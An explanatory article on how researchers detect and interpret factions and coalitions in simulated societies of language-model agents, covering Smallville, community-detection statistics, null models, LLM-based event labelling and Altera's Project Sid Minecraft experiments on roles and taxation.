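# Factions and Coalitions in Large Societies of Language-Model Agents

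## Agent societies, factions and coalitions: the terms and the question

A society of language-model agents is a set of AI programs that share a world or a platform and can affect one another over time. Each program runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The shared world may be a game map, a simulated town, a social network or a message board. Since 2023, researchers and companies have put tens to thousands of agents into such worlds and reported friendships, leaders, laws and rival camps that nobody scripted in detail. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents organised themselves on a message board, with roles and task assignments that no person had designed.

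Such reports are hard to interpret. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about tribes, parties and revolutions, and they can easily continue a story of that sort. When twenty agents announce an alliance, they may be acting together for something they all gain from, continuing a familiar story, or doing more or less what the prompt told them to do. Predicting the group's next move requires knowing which of these is happening, and it is rarely possible to tell from the transcript alone.

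### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out whatever action the answer specifies, stores the result and calls the model again, with no person in between.

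In a typical turn in a shared world, the harness assembles a prompt from the agent's persona (text giving its name, traits, occupation and opinions), a selection of its stored memories, a description of what it can currently see, and a list of actions it can take. The model replies with a line such as "give two loaves to Ada". The harness uses its tools, the actions its code can perform, to make that change in the world. It then records the result, and Ada's next prompt includes the news that two loaves have arrived.

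Agents in such a world influence one another through text that ends up in each other's prompts. A group exists only in the world's records and the memories that the harness retrieves. This is why *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour comes from the model, memory, planning, tools and setting together, and that studying the model alone will not explain it. Two societies running on the same model can behave quite differently if one has a longer memory or a different opening paragraph.

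### The town of 25 agents

The historical starting point is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 in Smallville, a small simulated town. Simulating two days of game time took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

Most of the engineering went into memory. Each agent had a memory stream, a running list in plain English of everything it had perceived or done. The list soon outgrew what a prompt could hold, so the harness scored every memory and passed on only the best. The score added three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

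score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model rated each event's importance from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking out a crush an 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, once enough important events had accumulated, the harness prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories and stored these "reflections" alongside the raw observations. Plans went into the same stream. The model sketched the day in five to eight chunks, broke these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and could revise them when the agent saw something unexpected.

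At the outset, the researchers wrote a paragraph for each agent that covered its job, its family and which neighbours it already knew and liked. They gave Isabella, who worked at the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, gave Sam the intention to run for mayor, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. After that they did not intervene. By the end of the second day, the number of agents who knew about the party had risen from one to 13, and the number who knew about the candidacy from one to eight. Park and colleagues traced every claim to know about the party or the candidacy back to a conversation in the agent's memory. Maria asked Klaus to the party, and he came. Among the 25 agents, the share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 16.7 percent to 74 percent, or from about 50 pairs to about 222.

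Five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who did not, three cited other commitments, and the other four had told interviewers they were interested but then made no plan to go. Even in this friendly setting, agents' statements did not predict their behavior well.

Smallville showed that one line of prompt can lead agents to spread news, become acquainted and hold a joint event. It showed little about how agents take sides. Some agents supported Sam and others were undecided, but the researchers measured no camps, and a simulated person gives up almost nothing by attending a party. The agents were also too agreeable to quarrel. Isabella hardly ever turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it had nothing to do with her own interests. Park and colleagues suspect this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative. They add that describing agents as acting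 or going places is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency. The same applies to words like "prefer" and "loyal" below.

### Community, faction, coalition

Suppose thirty agents live in a world where food is scarce. Six of them camp by the same stream and chat with one another far more than with the other 24. They form a **community**, a set of agents more densely linked to one another than to the rest. An algorithm can find communities in a record of who talks to whom. A community is a statistical pattern and doesn't imply a common purpose, since the six may only be neighbours.

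Now suppose the six give their spare food to each other ahead of equally hungry outsiders. This makes them a **faction**, a community whose members favour one another and stand apart from, or against, others in the same society.

In a third version, a stranger attacks one of the six, and each of the other five gives up a day's food to help defend her. They are a **coalition**, a group of agents that coordinate their actions for a joint gain and keep doing so even when they have to give something up.

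A faction need not be a coalition. Del Giudice and colleagues had groups of 9 to 25 agents, running on several different models, elect a leader or vote peers out of a game. The whole group won or lost together, so agents gained nothing by backing others from their own model family. Yet whenever agents could see which family each of them supposedly belonged to, they split along those labels, and success rates fell from 96 percent to 81 percent. The agents favoured their own camps, but the camps brought their members no joint gain, and everyone lost. The team calls a split factionalism only if agents agree more with peers who carry the same label (a tendency called homophily) and the clusters in the record of agreement also line up with the labels. A society can meet the first condition without the second, because a mild preference for one's own kind need not divide it into blocs. This definition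 ties factions to a shared identity label, but a following that gathers around a leader or a grievance without any label is also a faction in the wider sense above.

Recognising a coalition in a log is harder. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a survival world, sorted events with a set of working tags. "Coalition formed" applies when two or more agents explicitly declare an alliance, "coalition maintenance" when they keep up supportive or defensive actions, "resource flow" when goods repeatedly circulate within a group, and "coordinated attack" when several agents target the same victim at nearly the same time. The tags are useful, but some are stronger evidence than others. Agents can declare an alliance without acting on it, and two hungry agents that independently attack the same weak neighbour could look coordinated. Repeated help comes closest to the definition, provided the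 helper gives something up.

### When a division into groups is stable

In game theory, a partition puts every agent into exactly one group, which may have a single member. The partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather be in another group, or alone, while everyone else stays put. Formally, each agent *i* in group *C* must like *C* at least as much as *C′* ∪ {*i*} for every other group *C′*, including the empty one. Nash stability depends only on each agent's own preferences, not on whether the other group would accept the agent.

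A stable partition may not exist. For example, if one agent gains from being grouped with a more capable agent, but the more capable agent does best alone, the less capable agent will keep following and the other will keep leaving.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents. In its worked example, three agents are each strong in a different skill. A group of *k* members is worth the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, and members share the value equally. An agent on its own gets between 0.30 and 0.34. The first two agents together are worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each. All three together have a higher average best score, but the larger coordination cost reduces their value to 0.07, or about 0.02 each. The only stable partition in this example is therefore three groups of one,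 so a society can be stable without any cooperation.

The team then ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, models now several generations old. Partitions were stable 41.8 percent of the time with plain prompting, 58.4 percent when agents were asked to reason step by step, and 73.2 percent with a purpose-built routine for weighing up groups. Consistency explains part of these results. If an agent gives the same answer to the same question with probability *p*, and *K* of the choices are close calls, the guaranteed minimum chance of stability shrinks in proportion to *p*^*K*. With *p* at 0.95 and ten close calls, that factor is about 0.60. An agent that always picks the same poor group therefore adds to stability, while one with better judgement but inconsistent answers reduces it. Stability also doesn't explain why members stay, and a "deviation" in this framework is a stated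 preference for another group, so an agent can deviate without giving anything up.

### Three explanations of a group

The least interesting explanation is a **built-in outcome**, in which the rules, prompts or personas make the result nearly certain whatever the agents decide. Ten agents whose personas all read "devoted supporter of the Green Party" will almost certainly cluster. Built-in outcomes are common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose later revision covers 576 simulation studies, found that 50.6 percent of prompts imposed constraints that fixed the outcome in advance. In one study of how belief in fake news converges, the prompt told agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". Ten of the audited studies concerned open-ended agent societies, and of those that gave enough detail to judge, only 37.5 percent avoided this kind of steering. That sample is tiny, but it gives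 no reason to think agent societies are exempt. Whether a prompt spoils a result depends on the research question. Selfish personas invalidate a study of whether agents are selfish, but they are appropriate in a study of how selfish agents behave together.

On the **role-play reading**, agents continue a familiar story about groups without tracking what the group gains or loses. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a model to a performer in improvised theatre, who starts with no fixed part and narrows down the character as the scene develops. In a society, many agents develop the scene together. If one agent writes "we, the people of the stream" and the phrase enters five other agents' prompts, each similar reply makes the next one more likely. Imitating neighbours also fits this reading, because the agent extends a pattern without regard to payoff. Models often recognize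 the experiment they are in as well. In the same audit, current models identified the underlying experiment from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised a version of this objection to an experiment on shared conventions, and the experimenters rejected it in their *Reply* (2025).

On the **strategic reading**, agents join, stay in or leave groups because of the expected consequences. They need not have feelings or state a motive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) characterises agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a stream is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay there even if blocking the stream did harm.

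More than one of these readings can apply within a society, and similar behavior fits all of them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) makes this point about cooperation. Agents in a population that settles on generous contributions may share expectations about what is right, contribute for advantage, or simply be copying. Observers cannot tell which from the contributions alone, so they need to vary the conditions or wait for something to go wrong.

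### Four tests

**Does the group go beyond what the set-up dictates?** Researchers can test this by removing or scrambling one part of the set-up and checking whether the group still forms. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the family labels so that agents saw false ones, the camps followed the false labels. Without labels, the camps disappeared. The split therefore came from the labels and owed little to any affinity between similar models. But the set-up did not fully dictate the split, since nobody had told the agents to sort themselves and they all had the same goal. The answer is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the group remains without the personas and instructions.

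**Do agents act on their stated loyalty when they have to give something up?** Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned agents to arbitrarily named groups and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the agent could keep nothing for itself, the label alone favoured the insider by a median of about 6 points, among the models that showed a clear effect. When the agent could keep points, the figure dropped to about 2, so much of the apparent loyalty disappeared once it required a modest sacrifice. A group whose members do make such sacrifices has shown more than talk, but they may still be role-playing, since a character in a story about loyal comrades would also give away food.

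**Does the group survive disagreement and defection?** Muralidharan and colleagues had twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four, with each group's contributions multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. An agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed, so it always earned more by holding back, even though everyone did better if all contributed. After an adversarial disruption, the agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions, so a group can state its norm again while members still hold back. Asking agents about their expectations also raised contributions, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points out of ten depending on the model, so interviewing members can strengthen the norm that the interviews are meant to measure. Groups in a society like Smallville, where agents rarely say no, have not yet faced this test.

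**Does the group change when incentives change?** This question bears most directly on whether agents are role-playing or acting strategically. Agents that track consequences should regroup if leaving becomes profitable or the joint gain disappears. Chen gave members of a poorer group a free move to a richer one. They did not leave on their own, but with the weaker models many moved when the richer group invited them. The invitation changed the story without adding points, which counts against a strategic reading, unless the agents took it as evidence of how the richer group would treat them. Staying is also ambiguous, because an agent may stay out of loyalty to its coalition or because it never considered the offer. Part of the difficulty is that agents usually learn about an incentive from a sentence in their prompt, so announcing a new payoff also changes the story. A cleaner test changes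 the payoffs and lets the agents discover this from experience.

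## Finding groups in records of who interacts with whom

The four tests above start from a known group, but in a society of hundreds of agents, researchers first have to find one. They usually turn the interaction log into a network of points (nodes) joined by links, then run an algorithm that sorts the nodes into communities. Each step involves choices, and some of them can create the groups that the algorithm then finds.

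### From log to network

Suppose that in a world of four agents, Ada and Ben spend a week arguing about water rights in replies to each other, while Cleo and Dov argue about firewood. Ada and Cleo also give each other bread, as do Ben and Dov. An analyst who counts replies as links will group Ada with Ben and Cleo with Dov, while one who counts gifts will group Ada with Cleo and Ben with Dov. Both networks are accurate, but gifts are closer to what "faction" means, because the giver gives something up, while replies record attention and include quarrels.

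The choice of nodes also matters. If the network includes only agents that post, a finding that most agents belong to a bloc does not cover agents that never posted.

Gifts, follows and replies also have a **direction**, which many community algorithms ignore. If a thousand agents comment on one popular agent and never get an answer, ignoring direction makes them look like its friends. Links also have a **weight**, which records their strength. Using a raw count of interactions as the weight favours talkative pairs. To avoid this, Del Giudice and colleagues measured homophily as the share of an agent's messages to a peer after which the peer's next vote matched the sender's. By this measure, a pair that agrees after 4 of 4 messages has a stronger link than one that agrees after 10 of 40. The choice of **time window** can also produce false groups. If Ada allies with Ben for ten days and then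 drops him for Cleo, a network built from all twenty days shows the three as a group, even though they were never all allied at once.

The groups an analyst finds can depend heavily on which interactions count as links. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) built several networks from the same twelve days of activity on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Linking agents that had posted in the same subforum, and keeping the strongest tenth of the links, gave 79 communities, one of which held 7,291 of the 9,999 agents. Linking commenters to the authors they commented on gave 56 communities of more even size. Linking agents that had posted in the same subforum, but counting only subforums of at most 100 members, gave 99. A network based on votes might have given yet another result, but Moltbook publishes only vote totals, so outside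 analysts cannot identify voting blocs.

### Modularity

Most of these studies judge a division by its modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan introduced. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it in a form that is easy to work by hand:

Q = sum over communities of [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *L_c* is the number of links inside community *c*, and *d_c* is the sum of its members' degrees, where an agent's degree is its number of links. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share expected if link ends were paired at random. Each link has two ends, so *d_c* of the network's 2*m* link ends belong to the community's members, and a random pairing would put both ends of a link in the community with probability (*d_c*/2*m*)².

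Take two triangles of agents, A-B-C and D-E-F, joined by a single link between C and D. There are seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

The split into triangles scores highest of any split. Putting all six agents in one community gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0, and moving C to the other triangle gives about 0.12.

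Larger networks have too many possible divisions to check one by one. The **Louvain method** is a fast way to look for a good one. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) tested it on the phone records of 2.6 million Belgian customers. *Validation of community robustness* (2016) describes the method as two alternating steps. Each agent starts in its own community. In the first step, the algorithm takes the agents one at a time and moves each into the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, repeating this until no move raises it further. In the second step, it collapses each community into a single node, then starts again on the smaller network.

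In the example, grouping A with B raises the score by 0.10, while grouping it with C raises it by only 0.08, so A joins B. C then joins A and B because that raises the score by 0.16, compared with 0.05 for joining D. After another pass, each triangle is one group. Collapsing the groups leaves two nodes, and merging those would lower the score from 0.36 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

Louvain finds a good division but not necessarily the best one, and quite different divisions can have almost the same score. Modularity can also miss small groups, a problem that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, traced to the total number of links in the network. If the six agents above keep the same contacts but appear in a larger record with 25 or more links in total, merging the triangles raises the score. In a society of a thousand, maximizing modularity could easily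 merge a conspiracy of three into a larger group.

Analysts can counter this by multiplying the chance term by a resolution parameter. Higher values give more and smaller communities. Price and colleagues doubled the parameter for their two main networks because the default gave a few very large communities. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the number of communities partly the analyst's decision. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the whole problem ill-defined because researchers have not agreed on what a community is or how to validate the algorithms.

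### Agents that belong to several groups

Louvain puts every agent in exactly one community, so it can't place a trader who works between two camps in both. Label propagation can allow overlap. In its basic form, each agent starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours, until dense regions share one. *SLPA* (2011) instead gives each agent a memory of labels. At each step, the algorithm picks a "listener". Each of its neighbours sends it one label, drawn at random in proportion to how often that label occurs in the neighbour's memory, and the listener stores the label it receives most often. (These messages are part of the calculation, not text the agents wrote.) *On Efficiently Detecting Overlapping Communities over Distributed Dynamic Graphs* (2018) explains that the algorithm ends by discarding labels below a chosen frequency, and each agent's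 remaining labels are its communities.

Suppose 60 percent of the labels in the trader's memory are "stream", 35 percent are "hill" and 5 percent are others. The trader belongs to both camps if the threshold is 10 percent, but only to the stream camp if it is 40 percent. Any report of double agents or bridge-builders found this way should therefore state the threshold.

### Comparing communities with labels

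Researchers often want to know whether the communities match something else, such as the agents' personas, their models or last week's communities. Mutual information measures how much knowing an agent's place in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its place in the other. The raw figure tends to rise with the number of groups, as *FastAMI* (2023) points out. If each agent sits alone in both groupings, mutual information reaches its maximum, although such groupings are useless. **Adjusted mutual information** (AMI) corrects for this using the general recipe in *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022):

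AMI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The expected value is the average over random reshuffles that keep the number and sizes of the groups fixed. Identical groupings score 1, unrelated groupings score 0 on average, and groupings that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

Suppose each agent in the two triangles wears a red or a blue badge, three of each. If the badges match the triangles exactly, mutual information is 1 bit and AMI is 1. Swapping the badges of one red and one blue agent leaves two thirds of the agents matching, but mutual information falls to 0.08 bits. Random reshuffles of the badges average 0.17 bits, so AMI is about −0.11. Even the perfect score is weak evidence that the badges follow the triangles, because one reshuffle in ten would produce it. With nine agents in three groups of three, the chance is one in 280.

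Repeated runs are more useful than a single striking result. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each of their setups 50 times and applied four statistical tests to the results, two on same-label agreement and two on AMI.

### Random networks have communities too

A high modularity is not evidence of groups until someone compares it with a null model, because random networks can also score high. Guimerà and colleagues calculated what happens when 200 agents interact purely by chance, with a 2 percent probability of a link between any two. A search for the best division will typically find seven communities with about 36 internal links each, giving a modularity of about 0.5. If the seven communities were fixed in advance, each would have only about 8 internal links. The search finds more because there are so many ways to divide 200 agents that one of them is bound to match the chance pattern of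 links. According to *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021), random networks in which every node has exactly three links typically score above 2/3. The real networks that Newman examined scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

A common null model rewires the network by repeatedly taking two links, say Ada–Ben and Cleo–Dov, and swapping their ends to make Ada–Dov and Cleo–Ben. After thousands of swaps, each agent has as many contacts as before, but who meets whom is random. The analyst then runs the same community search on many rewired copies and checks whether the real network's score stands out from theirs. Hou and Ji (2026) ran this test on Moltbook replies in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* and found that the real score stood out.

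Passing this test shows that the network as a whole is not random, but not that each community is real. Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, added links to a random network so that six nodes were all joined to one another. The best modularity score was then far above chance (p = 0.002). The search more or less recovered the six nodes as a community, but also returned seven others that were noise. Similarly, one real alliance could make a map of eight "factions" look statistically sound.

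Peixoto's remedy is to fit a stochastic block model, which assumes that the probability of a link depends on the groups the two nodes belong to, and to find the division that most plausibly produced the data. The method adds groups only when they improve the explanation enough to justify them. On the same network, it put the six nodes in one group and all the others in a second. Peixoto considers such care necessary when the conclusion would change if the network turned out to be random. A conclusion about factions plainly would change, so it needs this care.

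A null model also has to match how the analyst built the network. Rewiring keeps the number of contacts but ignores where agents are, so agents that meet only because they camp by the same stream will still look like a group. Networks that link agents for posting in the same forum have a worse problem, because fifty agents that each post once in a forum become 1,225 linked pairs, even if none reads the others' posts. The Moltbook network of small subforums had a modularity of 0.90, and much of that may come from how the links were built. A fairer null model would shuffle which agents post in which forums and then rebuild the links.

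### Why members of a group resemble one another

Suppose the six agents by the stream form a sound community and all of them write that the hill agents are thieves. They may have held this view first and sought each other out (selection, the process behind much homophily). One of them may have persuaded the rest (influence). Or all six may have the same line in their prompts, or have watched the same theft. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that records of links and behaviour cannot in general separate selection, influence and the effect of individual traits without strong assumptions. Simple copying between neighbours can even make a lasting trait correlate with a choice that has no intrinsic connection to it.

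The shared prompt corresponds to what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, where people who are connected also share exposures that affect them all. This is probably the most serious of the three problems in agent societies, since hundreds of agents may run on one model with nearly identical instructions and can therefore agree without ever communicating.

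Timing helps a little in telling whether agents influenced each other. If they agreed before they ever met, influence between them did not produce the agreement. Agreement that came after they met proves less, because two agents with the same prompt may reach the same opinion at different moments.

Experiments do better than interaction records alone, and researchers who run their own agents have an advantage over sociologists in conducting them. They can assign contacts at random to remove selection, block messages to remove influence, or give members of one group different prompts. Researchers can't do any of this on a public platform, where the owners write the prompts and outsiders cannot see them.

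### Friends and rivals

In an ordinary network, a long feud looks the same as a close friendship. A signed network marks each link as friendly (+) or hostile (−), for example a gift as + and an attack as −. *Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) reviews the theory of structural balance, which starts from triangles. A triangle is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive, as with three friends, or two friends and a common enemy. If every pair of agents has a link and every triangle is balanced, the agents split into at most two camps, with friendly links inside each camp and hostile links between them. A weaker version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced, which allows any number of camps.

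Real records rarely fit a division into camps perfectly, so analysts count the links that are out of place, meaning hostile ones inside a camp and friendly ones between camps. A division that leaves 3 of 60 links out of place describes rival factions far better than one that leaves 25. But a count of zero doesn't always indicate factions, because if all links are hostile, placing every agent in its own camp leaves no links out of place.

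Ordinary modularity fails on signed links, which can be friendly or hostile. Traag and colleagues give an example with two groups of mutual friends, one of five and one of two, in which every member of one group is hostile to every member of the other. With hostile links entered as −1, an unscaled version of modularity scores a single merged group (13) above the correct split (−17). The fix is to compute the score separately for friendly and hostile links, then subtract the hostile score from the friendly one. *SignedLouvain* (Pougué-Biyong, 2024) adapts the Louvain method to this corrected score.

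### When a language model labels the events

An attack in a game log is clearly a negative interaction, but classifying a sarcastic reply or an alliance negotiated over thirty messages as negative or positive requires interpreting the text. Since no team can read millions of messages, researchers increasingly use a language model to tag them, as *TerraLingua* did with the tag "coalition formed".

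The main danger is that, because coalitions are rare, most of a model's "coalition formed" tags can be wrong even when its overall accuracy is high. Suppose a log has 1,000 events, of which 20 are real coalitions. A model finds 18 of these and wrongly tags 5 percent of the other 980, or 49 events. It is right about 95 percent of all events, but only 18 of its 67 "coalition formed" tags are correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way as AMI, is about 0.40 here and is a much better measure of the model's performance than the 95 percent accuracy. An analyst who draws links from these tags would be working mostly with coalitions that never formed.

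To measure such errors, at least two people should label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include events the model did not tag, since it may have missed some. If the people cannot agree on what a coalition is, the model's score against any of them means little. The labelling model should not see personas or group names, because the phrase "member of the River Clan" may lead it to label an ordinary greeting as a sign of loyalty. It also makes sense to repeat the labelling with a model from another family. Del Giudice and colleagues cite several studies in which language models used as judges favoured their own outputs, and a labelling model may similarly have the same biases as the agents about how an alliance sounds.

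Two further checks need no human readers. The first is to give the labeller a scrambled log that splices together messages from unrelated conversations, and count the coalitions it reports. The second is to check in the ledger whether agents tagged as allies are more likely than other pairs to share food or defend each other afterwards. If they aren't, the tag reflects only what the agents said.

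### What to report before calling a community a faction

- The definition of a node and a link, the weights, thresholds and time window, and whether the groups survive a reasonable change in each.
- The result of the same search on randomised networks, and what the randomisation held fixed.
- How much members favour one another over outsiders they had the same opportunity to help or agree with, and whether links between the groups are hostile or merely scarce.
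- How long the groups last, and whether they return when the society runs again.
- What the members shared from the start, including model, prompt, persona and location.
- The error rate of each label that a language model supplied, measured against human readers.

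## Project Sid: Minecraft societies of up to 1,000 agents

In September 2024 a start-up called Altera released a video of more than 1,000 agents living in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, farm, craft and trade in a world made of blocks. Altera's founder, Robert Yang, a computational neuroscientist formerly at MIT, called this "the first-ever agent civilization", according to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* The technical report, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), followed that autumn and describes agents that took up trades, paid taxes, amended a constitution and passed on a religion.

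Project Sid was much larger than Smallville, which had 25 agents, but smaller than the video suggested. With more than 1,000 agents, the game server could not keep up and some agents stopped responding, so the largest run the team analysed had 500. Most of the social experiments used 5 to 50 agents. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

### One decision behind speech and action

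Many agents of that period worked through a fixed sequence of steps, which made them too slow to respond to threats such as an approaching zombie. Altera's design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules at the same time. Each module is a small program, often a language model with its own prompt, that reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state. Separate modules handle memory, speech, goals and physical skills. A social awareness module tracks other agents' apparent goals and emotions, and an action awareness module compares the expected result of each action with the actual result.

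Modules that run in parallel can produce contradictory outputs. In the team's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module separately sends her off to explore. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

PIANO deals with this through a module called the cognitive controller. A filter first selects the most relevant information from the shared record. The controller uses this information to make one high-level decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe, and broadcasts the decision to the other modules. The speech module then writes the agent's dialogue from that decision, and the skill module turns the same decision into game actions.

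The controller affects how logs can be used to identify coalitions. If an agent without a controller promises to defend a neighbour and then wanders off, that could be a betrayal or a lack of coordination between two modules. A controller should make the promise and the action come from the same decision, so a broken promise is better evidence of a change of mind, a failed skill or a deliberate lie.

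Talk and action are not fully linked, however. Altera explained in its launch post, *What is Project Sid?*, that it had also built conversation modules that let agents chat about ideas "detached from reality". Agents may therefore announce an alliance in such a chat without having decided to form one. The filter also gives designers a lot of influence over the agents' social lives. Ahn and colleagues note that always passing social information to the controller can make agents highly sociable.

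### A chef's favourites and a network of likes

In one experiment, Ahn and colleagues measured favouritism by having a chef distribute a limited supply of bread, salmon and chicken among four hungry characters. They scripted how each character felt about the chef, from affection to enmity, but let him choose who got food. Over six runs, he gave more to the characters he thought valued him.

The chef's favouritism did affect who ate. But his task was to give the food away, so he gave up nothing by favouring his friends. He may have expected something in return, or he may have acted as a grateful chef in a story would. Making one of the hostile characters useful to him, for example as the only supplier of fish, would help distinguish these two explanations.

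The team then placed 50 agents with different personalities on a random map for four hours, or 12 days of game time. A language model scored how likeable each agent's persona was. It also scored the notes that agents had written about one another, on a scale from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Among the 31 agents that at least five others had notes about, the two scores had a correlation of 0.81. The slope was only 0.37, so an agent whose persona was one point more likeable received ratings about a third of a point higher. Without the social awareness module, the slope fell to 0.16 and opinions stayed closer to neutral.

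The designers supplied the personalities, and the agents learned about them by meeting. Since the "true" likeability score came from the persona text, the experiment mostly tested whether agents can detect each other's personas. Judgements improved as more agents contributed, and the correlation reached 0.91 among the 18 agents with at least 11 observers. Ahn and colleagues suggest that gossip or simple averaging could explain this. Averaging alone would be enough, because it cancels out individual errors.

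This network recorded who liked and disliked whom, so it could be used to look for rival camps. Project Sid reports that feelings were mostly mutual and that introverts received fewer ties, but it doesn't divide the network into communities or count its balanced triangles. It is therefore unknown whether the 50 agents had split into camps.

### Thirty identical villagers

In the experiment on specialisation, 30 agents started with the same personality, the same memories of where to find farmland, animals, trees and ore, and the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent received a prompt describing what the others were doing and could keep or change its subgoal. Afterwards, GPT-4o assigned each agent a role based on its subgoals, taken five at a time.

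Within 20 minutes the villages had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles. Their actions matched their roles, with fishers crafting fishing rods and artists fixated on picking flowers. When the team removed the social awareness module, the agents' roles became more alike and no longer lasted.

Roles lasted partly because the prompt instructed agents to keep their current subgoal unless they had achieved it or did not have one. That probably isn't the only reason, because agents without the social module also set themselves subgoals and still drifted. The designers also varied the village's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal called for a military society, and curators and collectors only when it called for an artistic one. Those roles follow fairly directly from the goal's wording, but the agents spread themselves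 across different jobs on their own when they could see what their neighbours were doing.

The role labels are also imprecise. One "engineer" repeated the same subgoal about automated farming five times, and the team acknowledges that "farmer" would have been an equally good label.

Sharing an occupation does not make agents a faction, since miners need not favour other miners. The village as a whole might have been a coalition if the miners' iron reached the blacksmiths and everyone ended up better off. The analysis does not show whether this happened, because it counted what agents did in each role and did not track goods passing between agents.

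Altera had found that its agents advanced fastest through Minecraft's technology when they communicated little and pursued their own goals, but such agents failed at tasks that needed collaboration. In another scenario, a queen delegated jobs such as crafting an iron pickaxe to managers, who passed them on to workers. A single agent's miscommunication could disrupt the whole chain.

### A tax, three influencers and a vote

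Each run of Project Sid's tax experiment had 25 ordinary citizens with different occupations, an election manager in a remote location, and three influencers who either all wanted lower taxes or all wanted higher ones. No run had organised campaigners on both sides, although TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* described pro-tax and anti-tax factions arguing ahead of a vote.

A run lasted 20 minutes and followed a fixed timetable:

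- **From the start:** The constitution sets a tax of 20 percent. Every two minutes, agents receive a signal to put that share of their belongings into a community chest within 20 seconds.
- **Minute 5:** Citizens and influencers comment on the constitution.
- **Minute 6:** The election manager, itself a language model, turns the comments into amendments.
- **Minute 7:** Citizens vote yes, no or abstain on each amendment.
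- **Minute 8:** The manager has counted the votes and updated the text.
- **Minute 10:** Every agent receives the new constitution, and five more rounds of taxation follow.

Before the vote, citizens paid about 20 percent in tax regardless of which influencers were present. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution set a rate of 5 to 10 percent and average payments fell to 9 percent. Pro-tax influencers pushed payments up. The team ran each condition four times.

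In a control condition, the team froze the constitution. The influencers still campaigned and agents still gave feedback, but payments did not change. Lobbying therefore affected payments by changing the law, and hardly at all by persuading individuals to pay more or less than the law required. In an interview, *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), Yang attributes the agents' obedience to common sense they get from the language model: "if there's a law, I should follow it".

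The citizens gave up goods even though the experiment had no police and no penalty for keeping everything. They appear to have passed the test of acting on a commitment at some sacrifice, though the sacrifice may have meant little because the experiment gave them no particular use for the planks and stone they handed over. As the team describes it, the goods in the chest were not used for anything either, so there was no joint gain for a coalition to pursue. The result fits agents that follow written rules better than agents that weigh consequences.

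The designers supplied nearly all of the politics, including the tax, the collection signal, the election and the campaigners. They also gave one anti-tax influencer a persona that favored a rate of around 5 to 10 percent, the range that ended up in the amended constitution. Influencers sent comments to the election manager too, so this range could reach the ballot without any citizen being convinced, although citizens still had to vote for it. All three conditions that Ahn and colleagues describe included influencers, so the rate citizens would have set on their own is unknown.

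Van Duijn and colleagues list taxation among the agents' "collectively adopted rules". The agents did adopt the amendments collectively, but the experiment's designers wrote the tax itself. In several runs, the citizen whose occupation was guard stood watch over the community chests between collections. This was more clearly the agents' own doing, because the designers had deliberately left enforcement out of the experiment.

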